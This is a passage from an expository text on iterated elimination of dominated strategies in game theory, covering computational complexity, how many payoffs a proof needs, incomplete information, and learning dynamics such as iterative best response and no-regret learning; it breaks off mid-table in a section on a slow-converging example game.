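A 3×3 game needs at most $6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20$ linear programs, and a game between two players with a thousand actions each needs at most about two million. Each program has one variable for each alternative action, one for the margin, and one inequality for each profile of the other players' actions. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that any linear program can be solved in polynomial time, so the full procedure also runs in polynomial time.

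Many of these programs are unnecessary. An action that is a best response to some remaining profile can't be dominated, so in the first round of the game with $x = 2$ only R needs a program. Once the dual program has produced a belief that justifies an action, that action doesn't need another test until elimination removes a profile that has positive probability under the belief.

Dominance by mixtures is even harder to parallelize. Knuth and colleagues point out that deciding whether any mixture dominates an action is equivalent to linear programming, which is P-complete. With dominance by actions, a single round is easy to run in parallel, and the only difficulty is that the rounds must run in sequence.

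These bounds cover only one order of removal. A game can have an enormous number of orders, but by order independence they all leave the same surviving actions, so the computer only has to try one.

### Why weak elimination is hard

Under weak elimination, one deletion can block a later one, so a single run shows only what one order leaves. Deciding whether some order removes a particular action is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether some order solves the game by leaving one profile. It is easy to check a proposed sequence of deletions, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

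Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993), in *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, proved this for solving a game when only single actions can dominate, with payoffs from 0 to 8. Conitzer and Sandholm proved it for both questions with payoffs of only 0 and 1, whether or not mixtures can dominate. In games with only these two payoffs, any action that a mixture weakly dominates is also weakly dominated by a single action. If a mixture weakly dominates $a$, every action in the mixture must earn 1 wherever $a$ does. The mixture also does better than $a$ somewhere, so one of its actions earns 1 where $a$ earns 0. That action weakly dominates $a$.

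Conitzer and Sandholm's proof starts from the satisfiability problem. A logical formula consists of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Their game turns each choice between true and false into a choice between two orders of deletion. For every variable $v$, Row has four actions, which earn the following against two of Column's actions:

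| | $c_v$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $P_v$ | 0 | 1 |
| $P'_v$ | 1 | 0 |
| $N_v$ | 1 | 0 |
| $N'_v$ | 0 | 1 |

Column earns 0 from $c_v$ and $d$ whatever Row does, and can delete them at any time. Other columns ensure that only $P_v$ can eliminate $P'_v$ and only $N_v$ can eliminate $N'_v$. $P_v$ can eliminate $P'_v$ only after $c_v$ is deleted, because $P'_v$ does better there, and while $d$ remains, because $P_v$ does better only there. $N_v$ can eliminate $N'_v$ only after $d$ is deleted and while $c_v$ remains. Row can therefore delete $P'_v$ or $N'_v$, but not both. Deleting $P'_v$ represents making $v$ true, and deleting $N'_v$ represents making it false.

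Each clause also has a column, which Column can delete only after Row has deleted $P'_v$ for some variable $v$ that appears in the clause without "not", or $N'_v$ for some variable $v$ that appears with "not". Row has a target action, which Row can delete only after Column has deleted all the clause columns. So some order of deletion removes the target exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

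For the formula "($p$ or $q$) and (not $p$ or not $q$)", deleting $c_p$, then $P'_p$, then $d$, then $N'_q$ makes $p$ true and $q$ false. Both clause columns can then be deleted, followed by the target. If Column instead deletes $c_p$ and $c_q$ before $d$, both variables can only become true, so the second clause column and the target remain.

To prove that solving a game is also hard, Conitzer and Sandholm add three actions for each player. While the target remains, these actions cause no eliminations and are not eliminated themselves. Once the target is eliminated, they allow elimination to continue until one profile is left.

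The same construction would fail under strict dominance, because deleting $c_v$ could never stop $N_v$ from dominating $N'_v$. Weak elimination also becomes easy to compute if each round must remove every dominated action at once, because only one order is then possible.

### Special games and restricted dominators

Some restrictions make these problems easier and others harder. *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2010) covers two-player games in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. *On Iterated Dominance, Matrix Elimination, and Matched Paths* (Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, 2010) covers anonymous games, in which a player cares how many others choose each action but not who they are. In the first three rows of the table, the problem is to decide whether elimination can remove a given action when only dominance by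 actions counts.

| Case | Strict dominance | Weak dominance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three or more payoff values | P-complete | NP-complete | Pauly; Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Two players, two payoff values | Easy, also in parallel | NP-complete | Pauly; Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Constant-sum payoffs | Polynomial; P-complete from four values | Polynomial | Pauly; Brandt, Brill and colleagues |
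| Constant-sum payoffs, reaching a given smaller game | Polynomial | NP-complete | Brandt, Brill and colleagues |
| Anonymous game, two actions per player | Polynomial | Left open; NP-complete with three actions | Brandt, Fischer and Holzer |
| Dominators that mix at most three actions | NP-complete | NP-complete | Conitzer and Sandholm |
| Bayesian game, one test against single plans | NP-complete | NP-complete | Conitzer and Sandholm |
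| Bayesian game, one test against mixtures | Polynomial | Polynomial | Conitzer and Sandholm |

**Constant-sum games.** Even in these games, a single run of weak elimination can leave an action that another order would remove. To test whether some order removes an action $a$, the method of Brandt, Brill and colleagues considers every pair of an alternative $b$ and an opposing action $c$ such that $b$ earns more than $a$ against $c$. For each pair, it deletes dominated actions in any order but never deletes $b$ or $c$. If some order can remove $a$, at least one of these runs does.

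Determining whether some order of elimination leaves exactly one profile is harder, and Brandt, Brill and colleagues leave this question open for constant-sum games in general. A single run is enough to test for Moulin's looser kind of solvability, by Marx and Swinkels's theorem, but one order may leave duplicate actions that another removes.

**Two actions per player.** With many players, even two actions each can make the order of weak elimination matter. In this example from Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, players $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ each choose 0 or 1, and payoffs depend only on how many of the four choose 1:

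| Number choosing 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Player $b$'s payoff never rises as more players choose 1, and it falls once, so 0 weakly dominates 1 for $b$. Once we remove $b$'s 1, at most three players can choose 1, so we delete the bottom row. Player $a$'s remaining payoffs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so we remove $a$'s 1 and the new bottom row. Player $c$'s remaining payoffs are 2, 2 and 3, so we remove $c$'s 0 and the top row. Player $d$'s remaining payoffs are 1 and 0, so we remove $d$'s 1, which leaves each player with one action and solves the game.

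If we begin with $c$ instead, we first remove $c$'s 0 and the top row. Player $a$ then has payoffs of 0, 0, 0 and 3, so we can remove $a$'s 0 and another row from the top. The other two players are now indifferent everywhere, so elimination stops. Each step removes a row from the top or the bottom, and the puzzle is to find a sequence that removes every row. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer found fast methods for special cases, but could not determine how hard the general puzzle is.

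**Dominators of small support.** People find simple mixtures easier to understand, so one might allow only dominators that use a few actions. Strict elimination then loses its order independence. Suppose Row has five actions with these payoffs against Column's three:

$$(7, 0, \tfrac12), \quad (0, 7, \tfrac12), \quad (3, 3, 0), \quad (0, 0, 3), \quad (1, 1, 1).$$

An even mixture of the first two actions dominates the third, and an even mixture of the third and fourth dominates the fifth. If we remove the third action first, no mixture of two remaining actions dominates the fifth, though an even mixture of the first, second and fourth does. (Conitzer and Sandholm's example has 0 instead of ½, which creates a tie, so the first dominance is only weak.) The proof of order independence replaces a deleted action with the mixture that dominated it, and the new mixture may contain more actions than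 the limit allows. With a limit of three actions, deciding whether some order removes a given action is NP-complete even for strict dominance.

**Bayesian games.** In a Bayesian game, each player first learns a private type, such as how much a bidder values a painting. A plan chooses an action for every type, so a player with three actions and twenty types has about 3.5 billion plans. Deciding whether any single plan dominates a given plan is NP-complete, but deciding whether a mixture of plans dominates it takes polynomial time. A linear program can choose probabilities separately for each type, because the expected payoff is a sum over types.

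Checking whether a single plan dominates another is hard because it can require deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Let each of Row's types stand for a variable in the formula, with all types equally likely, and let each of Column's actions stand for a clause. Every type can choose true, false or pass. Passing earns 0. Choosing true or false earns the number of variables if that choice satisfies Column's clause and −1 if it doesn't. With three variables, a plan that never passes earns at least $(3 - 1 - 1)/3 = \tfrac13$ on average if at least one of its choices satisfies the clause. A single plan dominates always passing exactly when it describes an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conitzer and Sandholm also construct Bayesian games in which the number of rounds of elimination grows exponentially with the number of types.

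**Games played in turns.** Games such as poker raise a similar problem, because the payoff matrix can be exponentially larger than the tree of moves. Removing a dominated plan may not even shrink the tree, since other plans may use the same moves. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore tests single moves. The method checks in polynomial time whether a mixture of the other moves available at the same point dominates a given move. It works for two players who never forget what they knew, provided that the player moving has no later decision. In a version of two-player poker where the only choices are to bet everything or fold, repeatedly removing dominated moves substantially reduces the number of decisions.

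Gambit, a widely used open-source program for analysing games, can miss such moves. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a player chooses between a bet that pays 100 or −100 with equal chances and a move that always pays −50. The bet is worth 0 on average, so it dominates the other move, but Gambit doesn't remove the worse move.

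## Why the procedure needs the whole payoff matrix

In the first round of elimination, players need only their own payoffs. In the T, M and B game with $x = 0$, for example, Column can tell from its own payoffs that C is always better than R. Later removals also depend on the other player's payoffs and on what the players know about each other's payoffs.

### Whose payoffs each round uses

Row removes B because R is gone, so Row must know what Column earns from C and R. Column removes L because B is gone, so Column must know Row's payoffs and also know that Row knows Column's payoffs. Otherwise, for all Column knows, Row might choose B in the hope that Column plays R. To remove M, Row must know that Column knows all of this. Each round also requires beliefs about rationality.

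The later requirements matter even when both players know all 18 numbers in the table. Suppose Row has found out that $x = 0$, but Column thinks Row may still believe that $x = 4$. Row avoids B, but Column can't be sure of that, so L remains a reasonable choice for Column. If Row knows about Column's doubt, M remains reasonable for Row. Four profiles then survive instead of one.

Bernheim avoided this problem by assuming that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. He called the restriction inessential because an earlier version of his paper had allowed for incomplete information. The definition extends to that case, but the prediction can become much weaker. An outside analyst who runs the elimination also needs the payoffs, and has to assume that the players are working from the same ones.

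### One payoff that decides the result

Here is the game again, with Column's payoff $x$ at (B, R) left open:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| M | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, $x$ |

The surviving set depends on $x$ as follows:

| Value of $x$ | Surviving profiles |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | (T, C) only |
| From 3 to 5 | All nine |
| Above 5 | T or B with C or R |

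At $x = 3$, no mixture dominates R any longer, as the earlier calculation showed. R and B are best responses to each other, so both survive, and so do L and M. If $x$ is above 5, a mixture of C and R with slightly more than half the weight on C dominates L. Once L is eliminated, mixing T and B equally doesn't quite dominate M, but a mixture with a weight on T between one half and three quarters does.

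The result depends on $x$, a payoff in a cell that the players do not reach at the solution (T, C). Raising $x$ from 2.99 to 3 does not change the payoffs at (T, C) or what either player could get by deviating from it, and (T, C) is an equilibrium for every $x$. But at $x = 3$, (B, R) is also an equilibrium, and it pays 4 and 3, which is better for both players than the 3 and 2 they get at (T, C).

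The jump also shows how much the prediction can depend on tiny losses. At $x = 2.99$, a Column player who expects B loses only 0.01 by choosing R instead of L. Elimination still rules out R for certain, and the other three removals follow from that. An analyst who has measured $x$ as $2.99 \pm 0.02$ can't say whether one profile survives or nine.

### How much of the table a proof needs

A finished elimination doesn't always use every number. With $x = 0$, these 13 of the 18 payoffs are enough to prove that only (T, C) survives:

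| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | –, 1 |
| M | –, 1 | 2, 2 | –, 0 |
| B | 1, – | 1, 1 | –, 0 |

We can remove R by comparing Column's six payoffs for C and R. We can then remove B by comparing Row's payoffs for T and B against L and C, which uses four more numbers. To remove L, we need Column's payoffs for L against T and M, which we compare with the payoffs for C that we already have. To remove M, we need only Row's payoff at (M, C), which we compare with the one at (T, C). The five missing payoffs don't affect the result. If Row earned a million at (B, R), the game would still end at (T, C), because Column never chooses R.

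But you can't tell which payoffs are unnecessary without seeing the others. With $x = 2$, the mixture that removes R includes L, so the proof also needs Column's payoff at (B, L), which was irrelevant when $x$ was 0. The number of payoffs needed rises to 14.

Proving that actions survive can require even more payoffs. In Matching Pennies every action survives, and proving it requires all eight payoffs. A large enough change to any one of them, in the right direction, makes an action strictly dominated, and iterated elimination then leaves a single profile. Seven of the payoffs are therefore not enough to tell whether every action survives or only one profile does. Proving that even a single action survives can require all of its player's payoffs. In the example where Row's first two actions give (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the third gives 1.1 against either column, the third action becomes strictly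 dominated if any of the first four numbers is raised far enough or either 1.1 is lowered far enough.

Some surviving actions can be confirmed from only part of the matrix. Row's three payoffs against C and Column's three against T are enough to confirm that (T, C) is an equilibrium, and therefore that T and C survive. Confirming that every other action is eliminated takes more than these six payoffs.

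With $N$ players and $A$ actions each, the table has $A^N$ profiles and a payoff for each player at every profile, so it contains

$$N \cdot A^N$$

numbers. Two players with ten actions each have 200. Ten players with ten actions each have $10^{11}$, or a hundred billion. To show in the first round that one action dominates another, someone has to know both payoffs against every profile of the other players. That takes 20 numbers in the two-player game and two billion in the ten-player game. The elimination algorithms are fast relative to the size of the table, but with many players the table itself is the obstacle.

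### Learning payoffs from noisy samples

If no payoff table exists, one can try to build it by playing the game. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games*, study how many plays this takes when each player sees only a random payoff whose average is the true one. They allow a tolerance $\Delta$ because no finite number of noisy observations can distinguish $x = 3$ from an $x$ just below it. The task is to answer "yes" if a given action survives ordinary elimination and "no" if elimination removes it even when every dominator must be better by at least $\Delta$. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

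They prove that for any $\Delta$ below 0.1 there are games in which answering correctly with probability 0.9 takes a number of samples of order

$$\frac{A^{N-1}}{\Delta^2}.$$

The proof compares two nearly identical kinds of game. In the basic game, the first $N-1$ players always earn 0. The last player earns 0 from action 1 and $\Delta$ from every other action, so action 1 is dominated by exactly the tolerated margin and the correct answer is "no".

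Now we choose one profile $a^*$ of the other players and change a single payoff, so that action 1 earns the last player $2\Delta$ against $a^*$. Action 1 is then the best response to $a^*$. The other players are indifferent between all their actions, so elimination can never remove $a^*$, and the correct answer becomes "yes".

The two games give the same observations unless the others play $a^*$ and the last player plays action 1. In that case, the observed payoff is $+1$ with probability $\tfrac12$ in the basic game and $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ in the altered one, and $-1$ otherwise. Telling these apart reliably takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ observations. Wang and colleagues show that any method that gives correct answers for both games must play $a^*$ at least $1/(10\Delta^2)$ times on average in the basic game.

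Since $a^*$ could be any of the $A^{N-1}$ profiles of the others, the method has to play each of them that often. With ten players, ten actions each and $\Delta = 0.05$, it takes 40 billion plays to decide whether to eliminate one action. Exact payoffs would remove the factor $1/\Delta^2$, but the method would still have to search exponentially many profiles, because the exceptional cell could be at any of them.

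The direct method is to estimate the whole table. It plays every profile $M$ times, averages the payoffs, and runs elimination on the averages, removing an action only if its dominator is better by at least $\Delta/2$. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it chooses

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{256\,\ln(N A^N/\delta)}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every average is then within $\Delta/8$ of the true payoff. Comparing two payoffs can double the error to $\Delta/4$. A true advantage of $\Delta$ therefore still looks like at least $\tfrac34\Delta$ and leads to a removal, while an apparent advantage of $\Delta/2$ is really at least $\Delta/4$, so the method never removes an action that truly survives.

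Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method takes about $N A^N/\Delta^2$ plays. This is roughly $NA$ times the lower bound, a small factor compared with the exponential part. For two players with ten actions each, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 21 million plays to estimate 200 payoffs. The constant 256 keeps the proof simple, and a practical method could use fewer plays.

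The bound applies to the worst case of deciding whether a given action survives. Finding a single surviving profile takes much less computation, because it doesn't require determining whether each action survives.

### Rankings and known structure

If an action can be dominated only by another action, and not by a mixture of actions, the procedure needs only each player's ranking of their own actions against every profile of the others' actions. Rankings are easier to find out than exact payoffs, since an observer may know that a firm prefers a low price to a high one in some situation without knowing its profits. But there is still one ranking for each player and each profile of the others' actions, so a game with ten players and ten actions per player has ten billion rankings.

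Rankings are sometimes enough to establish dominance by a mixture, too. For any $x$ below 3 in the T, M and B game, L is at least as good as R against every row, and C is better than R against T, the only row where L and R tie. Adding a little of C to L therefore gives a mixture that strictly dominates R, whatever the exact payoffs. Above 3, rankings aren't enough, because Column ranks all the outcomes the same way at $x = 4$ and at $x = 6$, but nine profiles survive in one case and four in the other.

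Known structure can reduce the number of payoffs needed far more. Suppose there are ten players with ten actions each, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many of the others choose each action. The others' choices can then produce 48,620 different sets of counts, so the game has about five million payoffs instead of a hundred billion. If each player's payoff depends only on their own action and that of one neighbour, as in Kneeland's ring games, a thousand payoffs describe the game.

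In a supermodular game, an analyst can find the highest and lowest surviving actions without using most of the payoff table. Each round of the ceiling argument described earlier uses only $A$ payoffs for each of $N$ players. Every round except the last lowers at least one ceiling, so there are at most $N(A-1) + 1$ rounds. With ten players and ten actions each, the search from above uses at most 9,100 payoffs, and so does the search from below. If the two searches end at the same actions, they solve the game using fewer than 20,000 of its hundred billion payoffs.

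The method also works in quasisupermodular games, a broader class that Crescenzi covers. In these games, roughly, a player who prefers a higher action to a lower one still prefers it when the others raise their actions. Only the direction of the preference matters, so rankings are again enough.

The saving depends on knowing beforehand that the game has this structure. Checking that from the payoff table would require reading the whole table. Economists usually derive the structure from a model instead, such as a demand curve that makes a firm's best price rise with its rivals' prices. The analyst then relies on a profit formula that nobody has checked against most of the table's cells.

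### When the players don't know each other's payoffs

Firms seldom know their rivals' costs, and bidders seldom know what a painting is worth to others. *Learning under limited information* (Chen and Khoroshilov, 2003) gives the example of the Internet, whose users know very little about each other or the payoff matrix. In such cases players can still eliminate actions if they know which payoffs are possible.

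*Rationalization and Incomplete Information* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) describes a procedure that removes pairs, each consisting of a possible payoff function (a player's "payoff type") and an action. If the players choose simultaneously and their beliefs face no other restrictions, the procedure removes a pair when some mixture strictly dominates the action for that type. The other players still consider an action possible as long as it survives for at least one type. *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance* (Bach and Perea) gives a method that reaches the same result without mentioning beliefs. It uses a separate table for each payoff function a player might have, and deletes an opponent's action from these tables only after eliminating it for every payoff function the opponent might have.

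Suppose that $x$ is either 0 or 4 in the T, M and B game, and that only Column knows which. Column rules out R if $x = 0$ and rules out nothing if $x = 4$. Row therefore has to allow for R, and B survives because it is the best response to R. Since B survives, L also survives, even when $x = 0$, and elimination stops. If $x$ is in fact 0, six profiles survive (any of Row's actions with L or C), compared with one when both players know $x$. The possibility that $x = 4$ blocks three of the four removals. In general, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi note, the surviving set under uncertainty contains the set that would survive under common knowledge of the true payoffs, and is sometimes larger.

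Uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. In an example by Bach and Perea, Alice and Bob each wear blue, red or yellow to a party, and each gets 0 if they match. Otherwise Alice gets 3 from blue, 2 from red and 1 from yellow. Bob gets 3, 2 and 1 from his favourite, second and third colours, but Alice can't remember whether he ranks them red, yellow, blue or yellow, blue, red. The elimination goes as follows:

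1. A mixture of the other two colours dominates each person's least favourite. Alice drops yellow. Bob drops blue if he likes red best, and red if he likes yellow best.
2. Now that Alice won't wear yellow, a Bob who likes yellow best is sure to get 3 from it, so he drops blue.
3. Neither version of Bob wears blue any more, so Alice is sure to get 3 from it and drops red.
4. Since Alice will wear blue, a Bob who likes red best drops yellow.

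Alice wears blue and Bob wears his favourite colour. Alice still doesn't know what Bob will wear, but she doesn't need to know that to choose. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that whenever one action survives for each type, the surviving actions must form the only Nash equilibrium under every possible combination of payoffs, so no player would want to switch after learning the others' types.

That condition fails in most markets, because a firm's best price usually depends on what its rivals' costs turn out to be. The damage can still be small. Take the earlier example of price competition, in which firm $i$ sells $1 - p_i + \tfrac12\bar p$ units and $\bar p$ is its rivals' average price. With a unit cost of $c_i$, its best price is

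$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 c_i + \tfrac14 \bar p.$$

If all costs are known to be 0, only the price ⅔ survives. If instead each firm knows its own cost, but knows only that the others' costs lie between 0 and 0.2, elimination leaves prices from ⅔ to 0.8 overall, and from ⅔ to 0.7 for a firm with no costs. This small uncertainty about payoffs widens the range of surviving prices only a little, whereas in the T, M and B game most of the table survives once a single alternative value of $x$ is possible.

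### How much the probabilities matter

So far the players have used only lists of possible payoffs. If they also have known beliefs about how likely each possibility is, elimination can go further. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) defines a procedure that takes these beliefs as given. An action survives a round if it is a best response to some forecast that meets two conditions. The forecast must agree with the player's beliefs about payoffs and the other players' types, and it must give probability only to actions still available to those types.

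Suppose it is common knowledge that Row gives $x = 4$ a probability of 0.1. A Column player with $x = 0$ never chooses R, so Row can't give R a probability above 0.1. B is a best response only if that probability is at least 0.3, so Row drops B. Against T and M, C is better than both L and R whatever $x$ is, and Row then chooses T. Only (T, C) survives, even if $x$ is actually 4. If Row's probability for $x = 4$ were 0.3 or more, six profiles would survive at $x = 0$, as before.

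This result requires Column to know Row's probability, and Row to know that Column knows it. Dekel and colleagues prove more generally that the actions that survive $k$ rounds depend on players' beliefs about payoffs up to order $k$, where second-order beliefs are about other players' beliefs about payoffs, and so on. An analyst who replaces a known table with probabilities must therefore still make strong assumptions about what players know.

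An analyst who doubts those assumptions can use the procedure in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017). It fixes which payoffs and types a player considers possible but ignores their probabilities, because players may have heard something the analyst hasn't. Row may start with a probability of 0.1 for $x = 4$ and then hear a rumour that raises it to 0.5. If Column can't exclude such a rumour, Column can't exclude B, and six profiles again survive at $x = 0$. This weaker prediction holds whatever further information Row receives, as long as it doesn't make Row consider possible something Row had ruled out.

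Players may also think that an opponent's action is connected with the unknown payoffs, even if the opponent doesn't know them either. In a game by Dekel and colleagues, two players each decide whether to bet on a fair coin that neither can see. If both bet, the loser pays the winner 3. Betting also costs 1, whether or not the other player bets. If both players could see the coin, the loser would refuse to bet, and the winner would then refuse too, to save the cost. If they can't see it and treat the opponent's choice as unrelated to the coin, betting loses 1 on average whatever the opponent does. But a player who expects the opponent to bet exactly when the coin favours the player has an expected payoff of

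$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = \tfrac12.$$

So betting survives their procedure, but it is eliminated if both players know the result or if they must treat the opponent's choice as independent of the result.

It seems strange to believe that an opponent who can't see the coin will bet at just the right times, but Dekel and colleagues defend this belief by treating chance as another player. If a player doesn't know what makes the opponent choose one reasonable action over another, that unknown cause may also be connected with the coin. They add that allowing correlation between opponents' actions, but not with chance, would give unstable answers. Under that compromise, adding a third person who sees the coin but has no stake in the bet would make betting reasonable again, because a player could think that the opponent's choice follows the third person's. I think independence is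 the better assumption for a coin in a sealed box, but allowing correlation with chance is safer for a rival firm's costs, where tips and shared sources of information are common.

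## Learning to avoid iteratively dominated actions when payoffs are unknown

Players who meet repeatedly can learn from experience which actions to drop, without calculating. Suppose Row and Column play the T, M and B game with $x = 0$ every day, and neither knows the other's payoffs. Column finds that C always gives a higher payoff than R and stops playing R. From then on, B gives Row 1 every day, while T and M would give 2 or 3, so Row stops playing B. Column then drops L and Row drops M, as in the calculated elimination, and they end at (T, C).

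Once Column stops using an action, Row's payoffs against it no longer matter, even if Row never learns why Column stopped. This process doesn't require beliefs about anyone's rationality, but it takes time and works only for some ways of learning.

### A condition on adaptive play

Milgrom and Roberts described a wide class of suitable learning processes in 1990, using a condition that concerns only what the players do. In a finite game, a simple version of the condition is that for every date $s$ there is a later date $s'$ after which each player chooses only actions that are undominated against the actions the others have used since $s$. The players may forecast well or badly, as long as they eventually stop choosing actions that only the others' old behaviour could justify.

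The condition implies, by induction, that play ends up in the serially undominated set $S$. Suppose that from some date on, everyone uses only actions that survive $k$ rounds of elimination. Then, after some later date, each player uses only actions that are undominated against what the others have played since the first date. These actions are also undominated against the larger set of all actions that survive $k$ rounds, so they survive round $k+1$. Elimination in a finite game ends after finitely many rounds, so play eventually stays inside $S$. If the condition rules out only actions dominated by another single action, play ends up in the larger set that remains when only actions of that kind are eliminated in each round.

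The 1990 result covers supermodular games, where play ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria. Its condition is slightly looser, because it also allows actions that lie between two justified ones. *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1991) extended the approach to general games. Faruk Gul had independently shown in 1988 that a large class of adaptive learning models leads to rationalizable actions in finite games.

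In the simplest process that satisfies the condition, each player chooses a best response to what the others did last time, as the firms do in Cournot's 1838 model. Fictitious play, in which each player chooses a best response to the observed frequencies of the others' past actions, also satisfies it. Fictitious play counts every past round, but the old rounds' share of the total shrinks until they can no longer outweigh the dominating action's advantage. This can take a very long time, and the condition sets no limit on how long.

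Players who don't know their payoffs must also experiment, which means sometimes choosing actions that look bad. Milgrom and Roberts point out that their conclusion still holds at the times when players aren't experimenting. It therefore covers players who try different actions and keep whichever does best on average, even if they know nothing about their rivals' payoffs or actions, or even how many rivals they have.

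### When the others react at different speeds

A player who sees only their own payoffs can also draw the wrong conclusion from experience. To compare two actions fairly, the player should try both against the same behaviour by the others, but the others may change their behaviour between the two trials, perhaps in response to the first.

Take the two Cournot firms whose price is 1 minus total output, and suppose that one firm changes its output once a year while the other adjusts every day. When the slow firm produces $q$, its rival soon settles on $(1-q)/2$, so over the year the slow firm earns about

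$$q\left(1 - q - \frac{1-q}{2}\right) = \frac{q(1-q)}{2}.$$

This is highest at $q = \tfrac12$, where the slow firm earns $\tfrac18$. At the game's solution, where both firms produce $\tfrac13$, it would earn $\tfrac19$. A slow firm that learns from its yearly profits therefore settles on $\tfrac12$, although elimination removes that output in the third round.

*Learning and Implementation on the Internet* (Friedman and Shenker, 1997) studies players with this little information who may also adjust at different times. Its prediction is therefore weaker, ruling out an action only if another "overwhelms" it, meaning that the other action's worst payoff is higher than this action's best payoff. Repeating this test leaves a set that contains $S$ and can be much larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing gives at least 1 and silence gives at most 2, so informing doesn't overwhelm silence and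 all four profiles remain. In the T, M and B game with $x = 0$, C gives Column at least 1 and R gives at most 1, so the test doesn't remove even R.

### Iterative best response

Players who can coordinate their experiments avoid this problem. In the method that Wang and colleagues call iterative best response, each player in turn tries all of their own actions while the others hold still. After everyone has had a turn, all players switch at once to the action that did best for them. Starting from (B, R) in the T, M and B game with $x = 0$, this happens (payoffs in brackets):

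| Round | Profile | Row's best response | Column's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (B, R) | B (4) | L (3) |
| 1 | (B, L) | M (3) | L (3) |
| 2 | (M, L) | M (3) | C (2) |
| 3 | (M, C) | T (3) | C (2) |
| 4 | (T, C) | T (3) | C (2) |

The players start with the worst possible actions, R and B, which are the first two that elimination removes, and they still reach the solution in four rounds. If the others' actions all survive $l$ rounds of elimination, a best response to them survives at least $l+1$, because anything that dominated it would do better against those actions, and nothing does better than a best response. Each round of best responses therefore leads to actions that survive at least one more round of elimination.

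With noisy payoffs, each player has to repeat every trial and take averages. Wang and colleagues prove that the method finds a surviving profile, up to a tolerance $\Delta$ in the dominance test, with about

$$\frac{LNA}{\Delta^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $L$ is the number of elimination rounds, and as before there are $N$ players with $A$ actions each. Their proof uses $16\ln(LNA/\delta)/\Delta^2$ repetitions of each trial, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With ten players, ten actions each, the maximum of 90 rounds, and $\Delta = \delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 700 million plays. That is a lot, but deciding whether one given action survives can take far more, because the number of samples needed for that grows exponentially with the number of players. Iterative best response avoids this cost by following best responses until they must be inside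 the surviving set. Some dependence on $N$ and $A$ is unavoidable, since Wang and colleagues also prove that any method needs about $NA/\Delta^2$ samples in some games with at most two rounds of elimination.

A surviving profile need not be an equilibrium. In a 3×3 game that Osborne and Rubinstein set as an exercise, if the method starts at (T, L), it moves to (B, L), (B, R), (T, R), and back to (T, L). All of these profiles survive elimination, but the players never reach the equilibrium (M, C).

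### What no-regret learning guarantees

Most research on learning in games studies players who act independently, without a shared timetable, and evaluates them by their regret, which is the extra payoff a player would have earned by always playing the best single action against what the others actually did. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round tends to zero (or below), whatever the others do. The best-known example, exponential weights, adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with these totals.

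If all players have no regret, the frequencies of their action profiles approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator again draws a profile from a known distribution, but each player must choose between following the recommendation and committing to one fixed action before hearing it. The proof that correlated equilibria exclude dominated actions doesn't apply here, because it requires that players can reject a recommendation after hearing it.

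Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. Two drivers each choose one of two roads. Driving costs 1 on an empty road and 2 on a shared one. Each driver can also pay a pointless toll of, say, 0.2, so each road with the toll is strictly dominated by the same road without it. If a coin toss sends the drivers to different roads and both always pay the toll, each driver's cost is 1.2. A driver who instead commits to one road without the toll meets the other driver half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither driver gains by committing to a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

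A stricter standard, no swap regret, removes this flaw. A player has swap regret if they would have done better by replacing every use of some action with another action. The drivers fail this standard because each would have done better by replacing "first road with toll" with "first road without toll". When no player has swap regret, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which give iteratively dominated actions zero probability. But play may never reach this set, so players may still use iteratively dominated actions.

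### The diamond in the rough

Wu and colleagues designed a game in which this approach is extremely slow. Each player chooses a number from 1 to $K$. Row's number $i$ pays $i$, unless it is more than one above Column's, in which case Row loses a large amount $c$. Column's number $j$ pays $j$, unless it is above Row's, in which case Column loses $c$. With $K = 3$ the payoffs are as follows (Wu and colleagues rescale them to lie between −1 and 1):

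| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −$c$ | 1, −$c$ |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −$c$ |
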